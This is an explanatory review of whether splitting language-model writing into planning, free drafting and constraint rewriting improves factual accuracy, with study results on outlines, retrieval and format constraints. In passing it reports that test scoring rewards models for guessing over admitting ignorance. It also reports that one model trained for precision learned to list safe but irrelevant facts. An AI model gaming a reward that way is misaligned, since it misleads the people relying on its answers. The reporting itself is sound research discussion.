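# Plan, draft, rewrite: does separating the stages of writing make language models more factual?

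## The three stages and the case for separating them

Plan, draft, rewrite is a way of prompting a large language model to produce a text in several calls instead of the usual one. The model first makes a plan, which is an outline or a list of questions or claims, with no prose. It then writes a free draft from the plan, before it has seen the constraints on the final text, such as a word limit, a reading level, a banned word or a data format like JSON. Only the last call includes those constraints, and the model rewrites the draft to satisfy them. The most ambitious of the method's several possible benefits is accuracy. A text made in stages might contain fewer false statements, or more true ones, than a text the model composes and formats in one call.

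### How a model writes, and why it gets facts wrong

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. *A Cognitive Writing Perspective for Constrained Long-Form Text Generation* (Wan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tokens already written become fixed context for the rest. To revise the text, the model has to write it again, either later in the same answer or in a new call.

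The probabilities come from training on a huge body of text, and the first phase of that training rewards resemblance to the text. Resemblance is often a decent guide to truth, but it fails where the facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't work it out, and 364 wrong dates read just as well as the right one. They also derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model (one without the later training that turns it into an assistant) should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that the later training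 only partly fixes this because most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how generating text word by word can lead to false statements. One unlikely but coherent token takes the text off course, every later token is conditioned on the deviation, and the result is a fluent passage about something that never happened. Kalai and colleagues caution against relying on this explanation, since their bound applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, however it produces its words.

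The snowball effect also looks small where someone has measured it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write biographies, then falsified the first sentence (with a wrong birth date, for example) and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but accuracy across everything after the first sentence rose slightly. Length had a larger effect, with 94.5% of claims true in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. The experiments suggested that this was mainly because the model ran out of facts it reliably knew. The study covers only one model and one kind of text, but if gaps in memory cause most errors, changing the order of work can't supply the missing facts. It could only affect which claims the model makes.

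### Precision, coverage and faithfulness

"More factual" can mean several things, and experiments on writing in stages measure different ones. The usual unit is the atomic claim, the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, began scoring model-written biographies by atomic claim because sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 such claims on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims.

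Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic claims that are true. Coverage, which many papers call factual recall, is the share of the relevant facts that the text states. Suppose a text makes ten claims about a subject with twenty relevant facts, and eight of the claims are true. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and its coverage is 8/20, or 0.4.

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source or draft, whether or not that source is true. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) scores texts this way, against a list of claims in the input and not against the world. It is the natural measure for a rewrite, and it can part company with precision. Here is the ten-claim text as a draft, with four things that a later pass might do to it:

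| Text | True claims | Precision | Coverage | Claims that match the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | – |
| Cut to four true claims | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 of 4 |
| New wording, same claims | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 of 10 |
| One false claim put right | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 9 of 10 |
| One true claim spoiled | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 9 of 10 |

The two bottom rows get the same faithfulness score, although one pass improved the text and the other damaged it. The cut version has perfect precision because it says so little. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score on their measure by stating fewer facts or declining to answer.

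Coverage is harder to measure, since somebody has to decide which twenty facts are relevant. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list automatically. They retrieve documents on the subject, have a model extract atomic facts from them, and rate each fact for importance. Overall, they find that models do better on precision than on coverage. On one set of general writing prompts, precision ran from 20% to 33% across six models and coverage from 4% to under 9%. But on another of their three sets, half of the models scored higher on coverage.

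Those precision figures are much lower than the 90% and more in Zhao and colleagues' biographies. Jafari and colleagues also tested biographies, on the same benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini scored 13%. It is a smaller model, but most of the gap probably comes from how the claims were checked. In practice, a claim counts as true if the evidence the checker looked at supports it. In Jafari and colleagues' results, the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the largest group of claims. Zhao and colleagues checked such claims with a Google search before counting them as errors. Precision scores are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within a single study.

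### The pipeline beside the single prompt

Suppose a museum wants a wall panel on the eradication of smallpox, written for ten-year-olds in at most 120 words and without the word "virus". The single-pass method puts all of these requirements into one prompt, while a minimal pipeline spreads them over three calls.

| Call | Prompt | Text that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | "Write a museum panel on the eradication of smallpox. Use at most 120 words, write for a ten-year-old, and avoid the word 'virus'." | None |
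| Plan | "List the facts that an account of the eradication of smallpox should contain, one per line. Leave out anything you are unsure of. Do not write prose yet." | None |
| Free draft | "Write a full account of the eradication of smallpox, based on this list." | The plan |
| Constraint rewrite | "Turn this text into a museum panel of at most 120 words for a ten-year-old, without the word 'virus'. You may drop facts to save space. Do not add any, and do not change the meaning of those you keep." | The free draft |

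Each call addresses a problem with using a single prompt. A model working from one prompt picks its facts sentence by sentence, so an early digression on Edward Jenner and cowpox can leave too few words for the vaccination campaign of the 1960s and 1970s. Planning makes the model choose its facts before it has written anything that commits it to a direction. The model then writes the free draft without seeing the rules, because following them may compete with getting the content right. While keeping to a word count and avoiding "virus", it may choose a claim that fits the rules over one that is true, or leave out something important. The free draft will almost certainly break the rules, so the constraint rewrite revises it to follow them.

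The pipeline in the table is closed-book, meaning that the model writes both the plan and the prose from its trained memory and retrieves no documents in any of the calls. A wrong date in the plan will carry over into the draft.

Designers also have to decide what the last call receives as input. In the table, it receives only the draft. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tests such a pipeline on images. The model first describes an image freely, then rewrites the description from the text alone to meet set targets, so it can't recover any detail that the first description missed. Giving the last call the original material as well would make those details available, but it would also risk adding new claims in a step that should only rephrase existing ones.

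### Neighbouring techniques

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and many current models do this by default in a hidden trace. This can resemble planning and drafting, but it differs from two-pass writing, where the model answers first and applies the constraints in a second call. One difference is when the model receives the constraints. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested both methods on tasks with a required output format. The thinking models had the format instructions while they reasoned. In the two-pass condition, the first call contained only the task, and the second contained the format instructions and the finished answer. A reasoning trace also serves a different purpose from a free draft, because the answer can depart from the trace, while the second call should preserve the draft's claims.

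At each step of generation, constrained decoding rules out every token that would break a formal grammar, such as that of JSON, and the model chooses among the rest. This guarantees a well-formed result, but the model still composes and formats at the same time. The method also works only for rules that a program can check token by token, so it can't enforce an instruction such as "write for a ten-year-old". Constrained decoding is easy to combine with two-pass generation, and Lee and colleagues also used it in the second call of their two-pass runs.

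Corrective revision is the one most easily confused with a constraint rewrite, because both take a draft and return a new version. Corrective revision finds false claims and repairs them. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, is an example. A constraint rewrite should leave every claim unchanged, but a corrective pass should do so only if the draft had no false claims. A prompt such as "improve this text and make it fit 120 words" combines the two tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether a claim was changed to correct it or by accident.

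### Stories first, facts later

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), an early system with recognisable stages, was built to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words with GPT-3, which tended to lose track of the plot well before that length. Its Plan module turned a premise into a setting, a few characters and a three-point outline. Its Draft module then wrote the story passage by passage, building a new prompt for each from the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the previous passage. Yang and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of chain-of-thought prompting, so the two ideas overlapped from the start.

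The names of the other two modules may mislead readers who have just seen the pipeline above. "Rewrite" ranked alternative continuations by their coherence with the story and their relevance to the outline, and kept the best one without rewording it. "Edit" looked for contradictions in what the story said about its characters, such as an age or an occupation that changed between passages, and tried to fix them. Yang and colleagues call this "factual consistency", but the facts are about fictional characters, so they can be checked only against the rest of the story.

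Human judges found 60% of the Re3 stories coherent and 64% relevant to the premise. For stories that GPT-3 wrote in a rolling window without a plan, the figures were 46% and 44%. Coherence and relevance fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed either the Plan module or the ranking of continuations, but removing the Edit module made no significant difference. The Edit module's detector was only moderately better than chance at spotting contradictions, and the editing step sometimes made unrequested changes.

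Re3 took its stages from the way people write, and later systems have drawn theirs from the psychology of writing, as Wan and colleagues' CogWriter does explicitly. The usual source is the model that Linda Flower and John Hayes developed around 1980, which divides writing into planning, translating ideas into words, and reviewing. The model gives less support to a pipeline than these labels suggest. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) stress in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* that people in Flower and Hayes's account switch constantly between the three processes, revising while they draft and planning while they revise, and they object to writing tools that turn the processes into literal stages. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) add in *The Work of Writing* that Hayes's 2012 revision of the model no longer treats planning and revision as basic processes.

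Psychology offers a reason why separating the stages might help. In the original model, as Galbraith and Baaijen describe it, writing is difficult mainly because a mind with limited capacity has to handle content, wording and audience together. Drafting strategies reduce this overload by dealing with them at different times. Kellogg (1988), in *Attentional Overload And Writing Performance*, tested two such strategies on human writers. Those who prepared an outline produced documents that judges rated higher, and a mental outline worked as well as a written one. Starting with a rough draft rather than a polished one did not improve quality. Kellogg, in *Writing Performance*, found the same pattern when college students wrote letters. The evidence from people therefore favours outlining but not rough drafting, and it concerns quality as judges saw it, not the truth of what the writers said.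 Only experiments on language models can show whether anything like overload occurs in them.

### The four premises

The argument that separate stages make a text more factual rests on four claims, and each of them could fail while the others hold.

1. **A plan leads to more accurate content.** The test is the same model on the same subject, with and without a plan. A gain in organisation or in the number of facts would not be enough, since a longer list of facts can raise coverage and lower precision together.
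2. **Constraints imposed during composition cost true content.** If a model writes just as accurately with the rules in its prompt, a free draft has nothing to recover. Some loss is also unavoidable under any method. A panel of 120 words can't hold everything in a 600-word draft, so the loss that counts is whatever comes on top of that.
3. **A later pass can meet the constraints or correct errors.** These are two abilities, and a model may have one without the other. Getting a text under 120 words takes no knowledge of smallpox. Catching a wrong date does.
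4. **That pass leaves true claims intact.** Suppose the draft says that the last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. A rewrite for children might shorten this to "the last case was in 1977", which is false, because a laboratory in Birmingham was the source of another in 1978. Such a change is drift, an unrequested change in what a text claims, and the sentence that results reads perfectly well.

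The premises don't all support the same procedure. If only the first is true, it makes sense to plan and then write in a single pass with the rules provided. If the second is true and the fourth is false, the damage still occurs, but in the rewrite instead of the draft.

Whether the pipeline is more precise than single-pass writing depends heavily on the later pass. Let p be the precision of the free draft, d the share of its true claims that the pass makes false, and c the share of its false claims that the pass corrects. If the pass neither adds nor drops claims, the final text has a precision of p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c. Suppose the free draft reaches 0.9, single-pass writing reaches 0.8, and the pass only applies constraints, so c is zero. The pipeline is then more precise only if d is below 1/9.

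## What a plan can do for accuracy

The first premise is that a plan makes the content more accurate, but what counts as a plan varies widely between writing systems. The simplest is an outline of headings, such as "The disease", "Early vaccines" and "The global campaign" for the smallpox panel. It sets the topics and their order but not the facts. A list of questions ("Where did the last natural case occur?") is more specific, because each question asks for a fact that the model may or may not have learned. A third kind of plan links its headings or questions to retrieved documents, which are in the model's prompt as it writes. Headings and questions can organise what the model has already learned, but new information has to come from the documents.

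### Outlines from memory

A closed-book outline can't add facts the model never stored, but it might help the model recall facts it did store. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on hard factual questions with short answers, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt as a list, with reasoning switched off. Over repeated attempts, the model was more likely to produce the right answer with this list than with meaningless filler of similar length. In one case, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the kings before him.

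When Gekhman and colleagues replaced whole reasoning traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning. It rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Some of the benefit of writing anything first therefore comes from extra computation, so a fair test of an outline would compare it with filler of the same length.

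Answers are wrong more often when the list contains false facts. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain some of the gap. When Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, the gap was smaller but didn't disappear. False facts in a plan should be a greater risk in long texts, where the planned items are usually meant to appear in the text.

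An outline is also supposed to settle the model's claims early and prevent digressions. Settling claims early could help because a model that has already written "She studied at" has to name a university, even if that name is likely to be wrong. Preventing digressions probably helps coverage more than precision, since a long digression takes up space but doesn't seem to make later claims less accurate. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section about a person's early life, followed by one about their career. About 92.5% of the claims in the career section were true when the first section was 100 words long, and the percentage was nearly the same when it was 400.

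An outline can also reduce accuracy, because every heading commits the model to writing something under it. *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (Godbole, Monath and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the novelist Lorrie Moore by Falcon 180B, a model from 2023. The titles of Moore's books were right, but her birthplace, the university of her master's degree and the details of her awards were wrong. A standard outline with the headings "Early life", "Education" and "Awards" would have steered the model towards the details it got wrong.

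Accuracy also depends on how much text goes under each heading. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for either 400 words on one part of someone's life or 200 words on each of two parts, and pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and career, 86.0% of claims were true when the model wrote about one topic at a time, and 88.3% when it split the words between two. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. The researchers chose the topics, so the experiment didn't test a model's own outlines. But it suggests that a plan with several subheadings under a subject the model knows little about would lower precision, while one that spreads the same number of words over more subjects might raise it a little.

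Much of the evidence that outlines improve a text comes from fiction, where these risks hardly arise. In *Plan Before You Write* (Lewenberg, Sheftel and Karov, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through 13 steps, including designing the hero's desires, planning a plot twist and revising the twist to remove improbable events. An automatic rater, built from yes/no questions about narrative structure, scored the resulting stories at 54.0%, stories written from a three-part plan at 38.2% and unplanned stories at 21.6%. Human raters also preferred the planned story in 68.5% of 35 comparisons. These ratings did not measure factual accuracy, and the raters found some of the stories less plausible.

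A good plan only helps if the model follows it. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), the score for how well chapters matched their plans was 73.1% for the first chapter and 65.4% for the second, and then gradually fell. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven writing methods, mostly on novels, and found that the ranking of their outlines matched the ranking of their finished texts only moderately. This result is tentative because the finished texts came from a small subset of the cases and one model both wrote and judged everything.

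Following a plan is a more definite task when the plan is a list of claims. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* describes two versions of this task, one in which the model must include every claim on the list and add nothing, and another in which it selects the relevant claims. A model trained for this task raised factual precision by 30.5% on a test about people's birthplaces when used as part of a larger pipeline.

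### Thinking before a long answer

The most direct test of the premise would have a model write long answers without retrieval, with and without an outline, and score the atomic claims for accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) came close in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but they studied free-form reasoning instead of outlines. They ran models on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers and checked the claims with web searches.

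Reasoning models did worse than comparable models without a reasoning stage. DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ made more true claims per answer than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 made fewer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is training aimed mainly at mathematics and code. The result shows that a long stretch of preparatory text doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer, but not that thinking causes errors, because the models in each pair also differ in their training. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

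They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reason about factual questions, rewarding it for precision and for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of true claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, so the gain in precision didn't come from saying less. The reward for preferred answers turned out to be necessary. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. A planner that selects only safe claims could also produce accurate but irrelevant answers.

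It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from thinking first. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same reward to answer directly, and such a model might have improved almost as much.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes CURE, a method in which the reasoning looks much more like a plan. The model sets out its answer as atomic claims and gives each one a probability of being correct. Training aligns these probabilities with how often the claims are true, and the model can leave low-confidence claims out of its answer. This addresses a weakness of closed-book outlines, which don't distinguish headings the model knows a lot about from those it will have to fill with guesses. But the filter depends on accurate confidence scores, and it can't separate wrong dates from right ones if the model is equally sure of both.

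### Plan-based retrieval

The strongest evidence for planning comes from a system that searches the web. Godbole and colleagues had models write short biographies and summaries of events in five steps:

1. The system searches the web for the name of the person or event.
2. The model reads the results and writes an outline, with a sentence or two on what each paragraph should contain.
3. For each paragraph in the outline, the model writes search queries in the form of questions.
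4. The system runs a second round of searches with these queries.
5. The model writes the text with the results of both rounds in its prompt.

They tried two versions of the last step. In the first, the model wrote without seeing the outline. Its prompt was the same as for a model that had searched only once, except that it contained more documents. In the second, the prompt also included the outline and the questions, with answers that a separate question-answering model had picked out of the documents.

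Two of the four test sets covered people and events with Wikipedia pages. The third covered researchers on conference committees, most of whom had no Wikipedia page, and the fourth covered news events from August 2023, which were too recent to be in the models' training data.

A second model checked each sentence of the output against the documents that the writing model had received. The strictest score is the share of texts in which every sentence has support. These are the scores for text-unicorn-001, the larger of the two Google models in the main experiments:

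| Test set | One search | One search, twice the snippets | Plan-based, outline not shown | Plan-based, outline and answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events on Wikipedia (233) | 68.7% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| People on Wikipedia (81) | 63.8% | 58.7% | 76.5% | 70.0% |
| Researchers (106) | 62.3% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 81.8% |
| News events (52) | 67.3% | 63.5% | 87.2% | 82.7% |

The gains look smaller when counted by sentence. In an average text, between 86% and 90% of sentences had support with a single search, compared with between 94% and 97% for the plan-based version that didn't show the outline. The version with the outline and answers produced longer texts on every set, which counts against it on the strict score because each extra sentence might lack support.

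The column with twice the snippets tests whether more search results would have been enough without a plan. For this model, doubling them helped on only one of the four sets. The smaller model gained from the extra snippets on three sets, but it still did better with plan-based retrieval when the outline wasn't shown. More results for the same query tend to repeat the same information, whereas a specific question, such as one about someone's doctoral work, brings up different pages.

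Another worry is that the plan-based texts had more documents to match against, which could have raised their scores. Godbole and colleagues therefore rechecked the single-search texts on news events against the combined documents of both methods, but the score rose only from 67.3% to 69.2%.

The best evidence that the outline itself helps is a run on the news events without it. The model wrote its questions directly from the first search results, and everything else stayed the same. The share of fully supported texts fell from 87.2% to 68.6%, about the same as with a single search, and the share of supported sentences fell below the single-search figure. So a second round of searches wasn't enough without questions based on an outline. The set has only 52 events, but the difference is large.

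Here the outline improved the search. The version with the best scores did not show the model the outline during writing, so these results give little support to the idea that a plan keeps the writing itself accurate. They also concern faithfulness to documents, which Godbole and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as truth.

The experiments are also old, with models from 2023 and a baseline that searches only once, for a name. Many current systems search repeatedly as they work, so that baseline is weak by today's standards. Even in 2023, the advantage of planning depended on the model. When Mistral 7B, a small open model, received twice as many snippets from one search, 76.6% of its sentences had support. The two plan-based versions scored 73.5% without the outline and 76.7% with the outline and answers, so planning gained at most 0.1 percentage points over a longer list of results.

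### Questions and answers as a plan

In a question-and-answer blueprint, the plan is a series of questions with their answers, and the model writes the text from these pairs. Godbole and colleagues credit earlier work on blueprints with making summaries more faithful to their sources. Unlike a heading, each pair contains a claim that someone can check before the model writes any prose. The answers come from the document when the model is summarizing, but in closed-book writing they come from the model itself and may be false even when the questions are good.

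The plan-based version with answers is a blueprint of this kind. If the question-answering model wasn't confident of any answer, the plan kept the question and added a note that there was not enough information and the writer should skip it. Deleting these questions instead worked less well. The share of fully supported texts fell from 81.8% to 79.2% for the researchers and from 82.7% to 76.9% for the news events, the smaller set, where the drop amounts to about three texts. A model given no question about someone's birthplace may still supply one, because biographies usually include it. A note that the answer is missing seems to make this less likely.

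Retrieve-Plan-Generate, another method from 2024, plans the answer one topic at a time instead of all at the start. The model plans the next topic, selects the retrieved passages relevant to it, writes that part of the answer, and then plans again. It can therefore take account of the text so far when planning each step, and it works from only a few relevant passages at a time.

### Retrieving before outlining

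An outline written before the evidence is collected may not match what a search can find. For example, a model may plan a section on the cost of the smallpox campaign, find nothing useful about costs, and still have the heading to fill. Plan-based retrieval reduces this risk with its first search, but *ConvergeWriter* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order completely. The system collects Wikipedia articles on the topic, uses what it finds to search for more, and discards irrelevant results. It then groups the articles by similarity, summarises each group, and writes an outline in which every main section corresponds to one group. The model writes each section from the documents in its group.

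Ji and colleagues compared this with four other methods on topics from real users' research sessions. Direct retrieval searches once and writes the article in one step, with no outline. The two-stage method makes an outline from retrieved documents and then searches again for each section. STORM builds its outline from simulated conversations between a writer and an expert, and OmniThink builds one by gradually expanding a tree of retrieved information. The first two columns give the share of paragraphs that Wikipedia documents support when two sizes of the Qwen3 model write the articles. The last column gives the share of sampled atomic claims that each method's saved documents support.

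| Method | Paragraphs, 14B model | Paragraphs, 32B model | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval, no outline | 36.7% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| Two-stage | 7.1% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| STORM | 24.9% | 35.8% | 50.5% |
| OmniThink | 53.9% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvergeWriter | 80.1% | 70.5% | 72.0% |

ConvergeWriter does far better than the other methods that use an outline, which supports the objection to planning first. Its lead over direct retrieval, which uses no outline, is clear for paragraphs but very small for claims. The claim figures are the more exact test, because a paragraph counts as supported if a single document fits it, and they show almost no advantage for a retrieval-first outline over no outline. In a separate measurement on ten topics, ConvergeWriter used about 66,000 tokens per article, compared with about 8,300 for direct retrieval. An AI judge did rate ConvergeWriter's articles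 as better overall.

These results conflict with those for plan-based retrieval, where planning before the second search clearly beat a single search. Length may explain much of the conflict. The texts in the plan-based retrieval tests were about a hundred words long, so a few well-aimed searches could cover every paragraph. Ji and colleagues generated articles of thousands of words, and the two-stage articles averaged more than 50,000, far more than their evidence could support. An outline makes it easy to write that much, because the model can expand each heading even when it has found little evidence. However, the two-stage method was a baseline built for the comparison, and a more careful version might not fail so badly.

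### Plans that change during the writing

A fixed outline also has no place for information the model finds later. Suppose the plan for a longer smallpox article ends with the last natural case, in Somalia, and a search for details of that case turns up the laboratory outbreak in Birmingham a year later. If the outline can't change, the model has to put the outbreak in a section about something else or leave it out. Plan-and-Refine, one of the whole pipelines discussed later, handles this by revising after the draft.

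*Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds to its plan as it works. The system starts with one task, writing the article, and breaks it into smaller tasks of three types: retrieval, reasoning and composition. It carries out each task as soon as the task is simple enough, and can use the result when deciding how to divide the remaining tasks. A task that depends on another starts only after that one is complete. In the smallpox article, the system would finish the search about Somalia before settling the structure of the final section, so that section could include Birmingham.

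Xiong and colleagues tested their recursive planning method on 100 research topics, using GPT-4o as the writer. An AI judge gave the reports 4.79 out of 5 for depth and 4.86 for breadth, compared with 4.30 and 4.58 for STORM. When the researchers removed the recursive planning but kept the same search component, depth fell to 3.74 and breadth to 4.18. In a separate test on stories, the method's advantage over a system with a fixed plan grew as the requested length increased from 2,000 to 8,000 words.

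The main results do not include a measure of factual accuracy, and high scores for depth and breadth are poor evidence of it. Ji and colleagues had an AI judge rate their articles on the same four qualities Xiong and colleagues used: relevance, breadth, depth and novelty. The two-stage articles from the larger model scored 4.54 out of 5 for depth and 4.46 for breadth, although the documents supported only 2.1% of their paragraphs.

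## Writing freely before applying format and wording rules

A model can follow a rule about format or wording, such as a request for JSON or for a text without commas, without leaving out facts, whereas a 120-word limit forces it to omit some. If a model gives fewer true facts under a format or wording rule, the rule didn't require the loss, and writing a free draft first might prevent it. Such rules are therefore the clearest test of the second premise, that constraints imposed during composition reduce the true content of a text. Most of the experiments, though, score answers to reasoning problems or rate writing quality, and few measure anything close to factual accuracy.

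### The 2024 dispute over JSON

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of getting structured output from five models. They put format instructions in the prompt, switched on the provider's JSON mode (a setting meant to produce valid JSON), or had the model answer in plain language and then convert its answer. The output needed only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

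On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% right in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% both ways. When models answered in plain text first and then converted the answer to JSON, most had almost the same accuracy as in plain text alone. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because the format narrowed the possible answers.

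Some of the losses have simple causes. On a task that asks for the last letter of each name in a list, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. Claude 3 Haiku's score on a set of maths problems fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON answers had syntax errors, which probably explains much of the drop. GPT-3.5 made almost no syntax errors on the maths problems, so they don't explain its loss there.

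In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts. One JSON prompt for the last-letter task told the model that it "must use the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output beat unstructured output by one, three and four percentage points. These gains are small, and Kurt works for .txt, a company that develops structured-output tools. His JSON format also let the model write out its reasoning before its answer.

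Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues used a second model to find the final answer in each response. On one set of recorded plain-text responses, this method gave an accuracy of 57%, a strict text search gave 35% and a more flexible search gave 61%. These differences came from the scoring method alone and were as large as many of the reported format effects.

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found more mistakes in the 2024 prompts. One told the model to choose from four options but listed seven, and some of the worked examples came from an unrelated task. These errors make the size of the reported losses unreliable, but they don't show that format rules are harmless.

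### The format tax

Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on six open-weight models and four closed ones. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. The researchers call the gap between a model's scores with and without a required format the "format tax".

Among the open-weight models, 76 of 144 comparisons on the three reasoning tasks showed a significant difference, and 72 of those were losses. Without constrained decoding, the models' average losses ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Significant losses were most common in maths, where they appeared in 40 of 48 comparisons. The science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, showed a significant difference in only 7 of 48. However, a loss of the same size is harder to detect in the science set because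 it has 198 questions, compared with 500 in the maths set.

To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues gave models the same format instructions with and without constrained decoding. In 36 of the 39 comparisons with a significant effect, the effect appeared with the prompt alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the decoder enforced the format. The prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6.

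The prompt may reduce accuracy by changing how much reasoning the model writes out. About 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Right answers seldom became wrong when the two were similar in length, but they did more than 40% of the time when the structured answer was far shorter or far longer. This is only a correlation, since hard questions could change both length and accuracy.

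Two-pass generation significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden trace before writing a single formatted answer improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

Some two-pass scores were higher than those of the free answers, so recovered accuracy doesn't explain all of the two-pass gain. Olmo 3 7B, for example, gained 4 points over its free answers on the science questions, and 15 points when it also used hidden reasoning. Reformatting adds no knowledge, so either the second call solved some of the problems again or the scorer found answers more easily in structured text.

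The newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did about as well or better when the prompt included format instructions, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy dropped by about 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, and some of its answers contained only a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." All ten models date from 2024 or 2025. If newer models have kept improving in this respect, format instructions probably reduce the leading models' accuracy only slightly on similar tasks.

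### Why a draft might help

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss through the mathematics of constrained decoding. The software rules out the forbidden tokens, then divides the probability of each allowed token by α, their original total probability, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this moves the model from its own predictions. It is the average of log(q/p), where p is a token's original probability and q its new one, weighted by the new probabilities. For every allowed token, q/p equals 1/α, so the divergence at that step is −log α. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat:

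- If α = 0.1, the cost is 2.30 nats.
- If α = 0.8, the cost is 0.22 nats.

The penalties add up over the text. Ten tokens add 23 nats at α = 0.1 and about 2.2 nats at α = 0.8.

Suppose a model would normally begin its reply with "The answer is", but the format requires an opening brace. Forcing the brace makes the model continue from an opening it would rarely have written, which can affect later tokens even though the brace itself doesn't select a wrong answer. If the prompt instead contains a finished draft and an instruction to convert it to JSON, the brace is already a likely next token, so α is higher and enforcing the format changes less.

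Reddy and colleagues build their method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, on this idea. The model first writes a draft without the format rule. Then the same model, or a smaller one, writes the final answer under constrained decoding, with the question and the draft in its context.

The theory puts an upper limit on the harm, so it can show when the harm must be small but not when it will be large. A standard inequality implies that enforcing the format can change expected accuracy by at most √(D/2), where D is the total divergence. A single step at α = 0.8 can therefore change it by at most 33 percentage points. At α = 0.1 the limit is over 100 points, so the theory doesn't exclude a change of any size.

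Across six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method raised the average share of maths and formal logic answers that were both right and correctly formatted from 32.9% to 43.5%. On school maths problems, the smallest model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest from 86.4% to 95.2%.

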